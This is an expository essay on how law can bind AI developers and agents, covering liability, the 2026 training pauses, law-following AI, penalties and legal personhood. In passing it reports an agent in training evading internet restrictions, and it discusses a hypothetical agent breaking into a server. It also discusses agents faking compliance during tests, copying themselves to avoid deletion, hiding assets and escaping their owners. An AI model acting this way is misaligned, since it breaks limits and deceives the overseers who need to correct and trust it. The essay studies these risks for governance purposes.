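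Investors can also sue a company for misleading them about safety. In 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about its safety record, a judge let the case proceed, and the company settled for $265 million. Publicly traded AI developers face the same risk if they describe their safeguards inaccurately.

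The law treats factual claims differently from expressions of enthusiasm. "We take safety extremely seriously" is usually too vague to sue over, but a court can check whether "We test our models in an isolated environment" was true. Promises about the future fall in between. A company that promises to pause while intending not to has lied about its intentions, and English judges decided in 1885 that a person's state of mind is a fact like any other. But a company that meant its promise in 2025 and changed its mind in 2026 usually hasn't deceived anyone.

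Deception law therefore does little to stop a company from being dangerous if it is candid about the danger. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend silence. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework and prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

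The table compares these instruments against the five tests.

| Instrument | Named duty-holder | Definite standard | Detection by outsiders | Outside sanction | Able to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Yes | For reports, but hardly for pausing | Partly, through reviewers it selects | None in the policy | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes | Partly, but OpenAI judges its own safeguards | Little | None in the framework | Yes, by halting |
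| Promise to embed evaluators | Yes | Not yet | Potentially good | None | Yes |
| White House Accord | Yes, six companies | No | Partly, through auditors they hire | None | Yes for audits, doubtful for preventing all hacking |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The developer's own framework | Partly, through reports and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Largely the developer's own framework | Partly, through reports and a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |
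| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Yes | Depends on what auditors measure | Yes, through independent audits | State enforcement | Yes |
| Deception law | Whoever makes the claim | The claim must not mislead | Partly, through subpoenas and insiders | Yes | Yes, by telling the truth |

The voluntary instruments all fail on the sanction. The statutes supply one, but they mostly leave the company to write the standard.

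### The pauses of 2026

Both leading developers stopped some of their work in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI revealed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, as Bilge noted, until 28 August. In September an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a broader pause for its most capable models, covering other training, testing and any use that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

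Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In November, Amodei declared a six-week pause in pretraining, according to the title of StanislavKrym's post. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.

These pauses are good evidence that companies can stop despite competition. The companies stopped while rivals were close behind and investors were watching, and they survived. A legislature that wants to require a pause can point out that developers have already managed several.

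But OpenAI decided when its pauses began, which models they covered and what would end them. An outsider could not easily confirm that the computers were idle, or that the right models were paused. Resuming a week early would have broken no law. Its competitors could also use the time to catch up, which gives any company a reason to keep its pause short.

Developers could try to solve this by agreeing to stop together, but that agreement might be illegal. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The firm thinks the Accord's plan for regular meetings on standards may raise similar concerns. A statute requiring every developer to pause would remove most of this difficulty, because developers would be obeying the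 law rather than an agreement with rivals.

### In defence of voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments are faster than law. OpenAI could stop a training run as soon as it noticed the problem in September, while a prosecutor would first have had to find the right judge. The Accord's signatories are due to have auditors three months after signing, while Illinois's audits don't start until 2028.

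Companies also know more than legislators about what to promise. Anthropic has repeatedly had to rewrite its definition of dramatic self-improvement, even with its own researchers and private data. If a legislature had enacted the first version, developers might still be arguing over a definition that nobody considered right. A company can correct a bad rule in a month, and Anthropic's change log at least shows readers what the company corrected.

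Voluntary commitments can become law. In 2023 President Biden obtained them from 15 companies and then built an executive order on them, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). SB 53 made the companies' practice of publishing safety frameworks a legal requirement. The Accord's signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops, and Crowell & Moring report that Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with many of the same elements. Even before commitments are codified, they can help a court decide what counts as reasonable care in an industry.

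I would not lean too heavily on Biden's example, though.

 

Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after it was issued, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. An executive order gives a promise some legal force, but the next president can revoke the order.

Speed is also a weakness of voluntary commitments, because a company can drop one as quickly as it made it. Anthropic's pause pledge lasted less than two and a half years and ended before the company announced that it had met its research threshold. Such commitments are least useful when they are hardest to keep, which is when the public needs them. They work best as drafts that companies can test while lawmakers decide which parts to make compulsory.

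### An order that nobody knows how to obey

A legislature can name a duty-holder, set a standard, and provide for inspections and penalties, but it cannot make a company able to do something that nobody knows how to do. For example, a court could order a developer to keep control of a superintelligence at all times, but if no reliable method of control exists, the threat of a fine will not quickly produce one.

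Courts are reluctant to punish people for failing to do the impossible. A judge jailed Joseph Maggio, president of a bankrupt camera company, until he would hand over missing stock. In 1948 the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back, reasoning that jail cannot make a man produce goods he no longer has. Like the "powerless" defence in *Park*, this reasoning should not excuse a developer that knowingly launched a system it could not control.

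Lawmakers have sometimes required things that nobody could yet do, with good results. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut several exhaust pollutants by about 90 percent within roughly five years, although the industry had no proven way to do it. The companies protested and won extra time, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Engineers could try another converter when one failed, but a developer whose method of controlling a superintelligence fails may not get a second attempt.

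The developer can still obey the order, but only by not building or running the system, or by building a weaker one that it does know how to control. A duty to keep control is therefore a ban until a method of control exists, and it would be more honest to draft it as one: no company may run such a system until it has shown that it can stop the system. Every company can comply with this rule from the day it becomes law.

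Someone then has to decide whether the company has shown enough. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. When OpenAI paused its training in September, it said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Under an enforceable duty, OpenAI's confidence would not be enough to restart the run.

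## Should legal duties be placed on the AI system itself?

A rule that nobody may run a system they cannot stop places a duty on people. Some legal scholars would also place duties on the system itself. The agent that broke into the wholesaler's server would then have violated the law, along with anyone who had been careless with it.

At present an AI system cannot break the law, because legal duties fall on humans and on legal persons such as companies. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares telling an AI system to follow the law with telling a cow to follow it. If a cow eats a neighbour's wheat, the farmer may have to pay, but the cow has not done anything illegal.

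*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making AI agents "legal actors". Lawmakers would have to treat an agent's actions as its own and impose duties on it, but they would not have to give it rights. The law already does the reverse for newborn babies, who have rights but no duties.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that slavery is the historical example of duties without rights, and they reject it as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a less disturbing precedent in Spanish law, which already recognises some actors that are not full legal persons. For example, an inheritance that no heir has accepted yet can be a taxpayer, though a human still has to file the return.

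The main argument for placing legal duties on AI systems is that AI agents can already read a statute, work out whether an action would break it, and behave accordingly. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, O'Keefe and colleagues think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. One could reply that it would be enough to require the manufacturer to build knives that retract, which in practice is also most of what they propose.

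### How the duty would reach the developer

Developers and users would have to make sure that their agents were law-following. A law-following agent does what its owner wants, but refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. In the flowerpot case, the proposal might work like this:

1. A statute forbids AI agents to enter computers without permission.
2. It also forbids anyone to supply or use an agent that its developer has not designed to obey this rule.
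3. The developer trains the agent to stay out, and tests it on servers with flaws like the wholesaler's.
4. If the agent breaks in anyway, a court can find that it breached its own duty.
5. The garden chain then has to pay, as it would for a clerk, and the developer may have to pay as well if its design or testing was inadequate.

The fourth step closes the gap that makes it hard to hold the chain liable as an employer is. For high-stakes uses, especially in government, O'Keefe and colleagues would also require evidence that an agent is law-following before it is deployed. This requirement is easier to enforce than the rest of the proposal, because every developer can wait for the evidence before releasing an agent.

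A legislature could close the same gap with less disruption by making the rule depend on whether an AI agent's conduct would have been illegal if a human had done it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already describe some of the risks from AI models in this way, as Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law*. Under such a rule the agent has no legal duty, and "the AI broke the law" only means that it did something that would have been illegal for a human.

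In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) expects the shorthand to become harder to use as agents do things no human could do, such as copying themselves, erasing their own memories or talking to hundreds of people at once. The Hugging Face attack is already a difficult case, because a judge can ask whether one clerk would have been guilty, but hundreds of copies of the same clerk exchanging 70,000 messages have no human equivalent. O'Keefe adds that the shorthand cannot cover rules written only for AI, because no human could break them.

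Lawmakers can get around this last problem by addressing the rule to people. They could replace "no agent may copy itself to a stranger's computer" with "nobody may run an agent that does so". For now, rules like this would probably achieve most of what duties on the agents themselves would, and much more easily. Duties on agents would become more useful if courts had to develop law about agents' behaviour, for instance to decide when many copies count as one actor.

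Many duties also depend on what someone knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts already infer people's states of mind from outward evidence, and could do the same with agents. They suggest a rule that an agent "knows" whatever information it received while doing the task. Under that rule, the flowerpot agent would have known about the wholesaler's login page. This could help show that the agent committed a wrong, but it would not mean that anyone at the garden chain had the guilty mind that a hacking conviction requires.

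### What could a court do to an agent?

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, lists the penalties scholars have suggested for AI agents. A court could take away an agent's assets, destroy or modify it, ban it from some activities, or cancel its registration. An agent has no body to imprison and usually owns no property.

An AI system can pay fines or damages only if it has property. The garden chain could give its agent an account with $50,000 in it, and a court could order the bank to pay that money to the wholesaler. The wholesaler lost $300,000, so it would be $250,000 short. The money would really be the chain's, so the payment would deter the chain, though less than full liability does. The payment would deter the agent only if training had given the agent some interest in keeping money, and that interest might also lead it to hide money.

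A court that wanted to punish an AI system by deleting it would have trouble deciding what to delete. One running copy of a model disappears anyway when its task ends. Deleting the whole model because of one break-in would take it away from every hospital and school that uses it. The developer would have to carry out the order, and the model could not offend again if no other copies existed. As a deterrent, though, the threat of deletion might do more harm than good. It would not deter a system that did not care whether it continued to exist, and it would give a system that did care a reason to copy itself elsewhere or conceal what it had done.

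A restriction is usually more sensible. A judge could order the chain to confine its agent to a list of approved websites, and punish the chain for contempt if it did not. This would prevent another break-in without destroying anything. It might also deter an agent that needed the internet to finish a task, although the agent could respond by getting better at avoiding detection.

A burglar remembers going to prison, but an AI agent learns from these penalties only if someone retrains it, puts the ruling in its instructions, or lets it read about the case.

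Loss of permission to operate is the most promising penalty because it works through other people. If every agent had to be on a public register, banks, cloud companies and customers would have to stop dealing with any agent the regulator removed. This would deter the developer, which could lose most of what it had spent on the model. The regulator would also need to remove close copies, or the developer could make a small change and register the model again. The penalty would not affect a system that rented computers under a false name, because it was never on the register.

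Kolt doubts that developers will willingly build agents that a court can switch off, because doing so would reduce their profits. He adds that even if people could still disable an agent more capable than themselves, it is unclear whether the threat of being disabled would influence a system whose motives may be very different from a human's or a company's.

### Obeying without fear

Human officials obey the law partly because they fear prison, disgrace or a hostile hearing. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, observe that an agent built only to do what its owner intends would lack these fears by default. They call such an agent a "henchman" if it breaks the law whenever that helps its owner and it expects to get away with it. Making the owner liable would give a henchman a reason to avoid violations that are easy to detect.

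The case for law-following agents is strongest in government. American law forbids the president to ask the tax authorities to audit a particular person. A human official who received such a request might refuse it or tell a journalist, while an AI agent that obeyed every order would start the audit. Suing afterwards is often difficult, because immunity protects officials and the state from many claims. An agent that refused the request would therefore give people a protection that liability does not.

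Kolt describes two attitudes an agent might have to law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to view it as a bad man would, caring only about the penalties. H. L. A. Hart replied in effect that many people take an "internal point of view", using legal rules as standards for judging their own conduct and other people's. If penalties have little effect on software, developers would have to give it something like this internal point of view.

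Getting an AI system to respect the law would be difficult, and confirming that it does would be even harder. In some tests, according to Kolt, simply telling an agent to comply with the relevant law made it more likely to do so. But agents can often tell when someone is testing them, and an agent that only pretended to respect the law would pretend most carefully during a test. Lawmakers could at least require developers to try. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and Kolt notes that obeying the law is not among its "hard constraints". Amodei said in February 2026 that, in principle, every such document could be required to begin with a section that takes precedence over the rest.

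An agent could also be too obedient. Most people approve of speed limits but would hate a car that reported them every time they broke one. Participants at the Cambridge workshop described in the *Proceedings* asked whether an agent should follow the wording of a law or its purpose. They noted that strict automatic compliance could enforce rules more aggressively than legislators ever expected. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want agents to obey every law perfectly. They care most about the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law.

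Requiring an AI agent to follow the law would not stop it from designing a more capable successor when asked, because that is legal in most places and would remain so unless a legislature passed something like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The successor might not follow the law, so a statute on law-following agents would also need to cover the systems they help to build.

### Agents that use the law and write it

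Kolt expects superintelligent agents to do more than obey or disobey the law. They would have three roles in the legal system, two of which Kolt illustrates with a start-up whose founder uses AI agents in place of employees.

- As *subjects* of law, the agents can break it in practice, whatever their formal status. One collects data from websites and may violate their terms of use. Another writes a glowing forecast for investors that may amount to fraud.
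- As *consumers* of law, they use it to get things done. They buy data under a contract, negotiate a licence for someone else's invention, and might go to court if the seller did not deliver. Agents have no standing to sue, but they could recruit a human to do it, and websites already exist on which agents can hire people.
- As *producers and enforcers* of law, they draft statutes, interpret contracts, help judges to write opinions and look for tax evasion.

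AI systems have already begun to help write laws and other rules. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a water meter ordinance that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates has indicated that it will use AI to draft national laws. Several Claude models helped write the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, including the first drafts of some passages.

Kolt thinks this threatens the authority of law as far as that authority depends on law's human origins. But a statute has authority because elected people could have read it and rejected it, even if they did not write it. Officials draft most statutes, and few people think a statute is less binding because the minister did not choose the words. The councillors in Porto Alegre did not know that a chatbot had written the ordinance, but it became law because they voted for it.

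That power would be at risk if AI systems drafted laws with superhuman ability. Kolt imagines agents changing rules faster than people can learn them, writing judgments whose reasoning no human can follow, and setting standards of care that no human can meet. The vote would then give people about as little control as a signature gives Aguirre's slow chief executive. Rost's argument about comparable minds leads to the same worry.

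Agents that help write laws also have a conflict of interest. For example, an agent that helps write financial regulations might make them more lenient towards agents that trade online. Because a few companies make the best models, the agent that drafts a law and the agent that interprets it for a judge might be copies of the same model, with the same blind spots.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a company's own values as a guide for AI agents because democracies make the law. This argument is one of the best for law-following AI, but it weakens as AI systems write more of the law. Kolt calls steering agents with rules the agents have made "dizzyingly circular", though he still hopes that humans and AI can shape the law together without humans losing their say.

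### Should an AI system be a legal person?

A legal actor in O'Keefe's sense has only duties, whereas full legal personality would also let an AI system own property, make contracts, and sue in its own name. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced, as a publicity stunt, that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. That year the European Parliament more seriously suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

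Chesterman divides the reasons for creating a legal person into instrumental and inherent ones. The instrumental reason is convenience. Suing one company is simpler than suing its 50,000 shareholders, and proponents hope an electronic person would similarly give victims someone to sue when no human is clearly to blame. The inherent reason is moral worth. Humans are legal persons because they matter in themselves, and if a machine mattered in the same way, denying it any legal status would be unjust.

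Neither reason persuades Chesterman yet. As for the instrumental reason, American law can already enforce a contract that software makes on someone's behalf, without treating the software as a party. Lawmakers could deal with most gaps in liability by requiring companies to keep records, supervise their systems and set money aside for victims. Holding an electronic person with no money liable instead of the manufacturer would leave victims worse off.

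On the inherent side, he sees no evidence that any AI system is conscious. A machine that talks fluently about its feelings may only be imitating people who have them, and people readily attribute emotions to things that have eyes and a name. Courts have been cautious even about animals. A New York court declined to treat a chimpanzee called Tommy as a legal person because he could not bear legal duties, though critics pointed out that babies cannot bear them either. The same test would give an odd result for AI, because an AI agent may follow rules much better than a chimpanzee while having no experiences at all.

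Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now. He would reconsider if a system ever showed lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability. This condition leaves open how anyone would recognise consciousness in a machine trained on human descriptions of it.

### The company as a precedent

When people call the idea of electronic persons absurd, the usual reply is that companies are legal persons too. A company has no body or feelings, but it can own a factory, sign a lease and pay a fine. Nobody had to settle whether companies have minds before giving them legal status.

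The comparison between an AI system and a company fails because a company acts through people. When rats infested Acme Markets, prosecutors could charge both the company and its president. The threat of a fine affects a company because its directors care about their jobs and its shareholders care about their money. An AI system has no directors. The people who could be fined or jailed are its developers and owners, and the law can hold them liable without making the system a legal person.

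*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes letting an AI system operate through a limited-purpose company owned by a holding company under human control. The operating company would own assets that a court could seize, and the holding company would bear ultimate liability and could reverse the arrangement. Brensing runs a project that advocates legal status for AI and is preparing a pilot with limited companies in the European Union.

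This design is much better than an electronic person with no assets, mainly because of the holding company. It depends on the owners putting in enough money and on humans being able to overrule the system. If humans lose that ability, taking control of the operating company would not give a court control of the AI. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has also warned that people could use companies run by algorithms to evade responsibility or hide illegal business.

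Other scholars think owning property could make AI systems safer, because they would have something to lose. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that systems with the right to own things and make contracts would have a reason to trade peacefully with humans. Kolt warns that these rights could backfire. Companies have used their legal status to gain influence over the laws that govern them, and AI systems with similar rights might do it faster.

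### Would it let developers off?

The main objection to giving AI systems any legal status is that their makers would use it to avoid liability. Chesterman gives the example of a driverless car that is its own legal person. When it hits somebody, the manufacturer says that the car should pay, but the car owns nothing. Courts sometimes hold owners liable for what their company owes if they have used the company for fraud, but victims usually have to fight for this, and people harmed by AI systems would have to do the same.

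O'Keefe and colleagues reply that giving the agent a duty does not remove anyone else's. They say the developer has created a new kind of actor and should be responsible for making sure it follows the law. Like Ayres and Balkin, they worry that companies could avoid obligations by replacing employees with software, which would be easier if agents had no duties.

The reply is right in principle, but it depends on careful drafting. California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI but still lets it present evidence about the fault of another "person or entity". If a later statute gave agents duties, the garden chain might argue that its agent now counted as an entity at fault. Where each wrongdoer pays only its own share of the damages, the wholesaler could recover just 40 percent of its money if a jury put 60 percent of the blame on the agent. The statute would need to make the owner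 or the developer pay the agent's share.

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, argues that holding humans responsible will not be enough in every case. A capable system might keep acting on its own in ways that are hard to detect and that nobody can adequately trace to a particular human decision. Fourie suggests that such systems might then qualify for legal agency, the ability to create legal consequences through their own actions. He insists that this should add to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers, not replace it.

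The flowerpot case shows part of what Fourie means. The manager gave an innocent order, and the agent committed a break-in, which was much worse than anything the manager did. Legal agency would let a court accurately describe the break-in as the agent's act, when it would be unfair to call it the manager's and strange to call it nobody's. But the wholesaler mostly wants $300,000, and a rule making the company that deployed the agent strictly liable would provide that without the court having to decide what the agent is. Fourie acknowledges that working out how to hold such a system to account would almost certainly be harder than recognising it as a legal agent.

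His argument is strongest for a system that has escaped its owner, because a duty on the owner no longer controls what happens. A duty on the system would still help if its designers had made it respect the law, since it might then shut itself down or report its location. But if a system has broken out of its owner's computers, its designers probably failed to do this.
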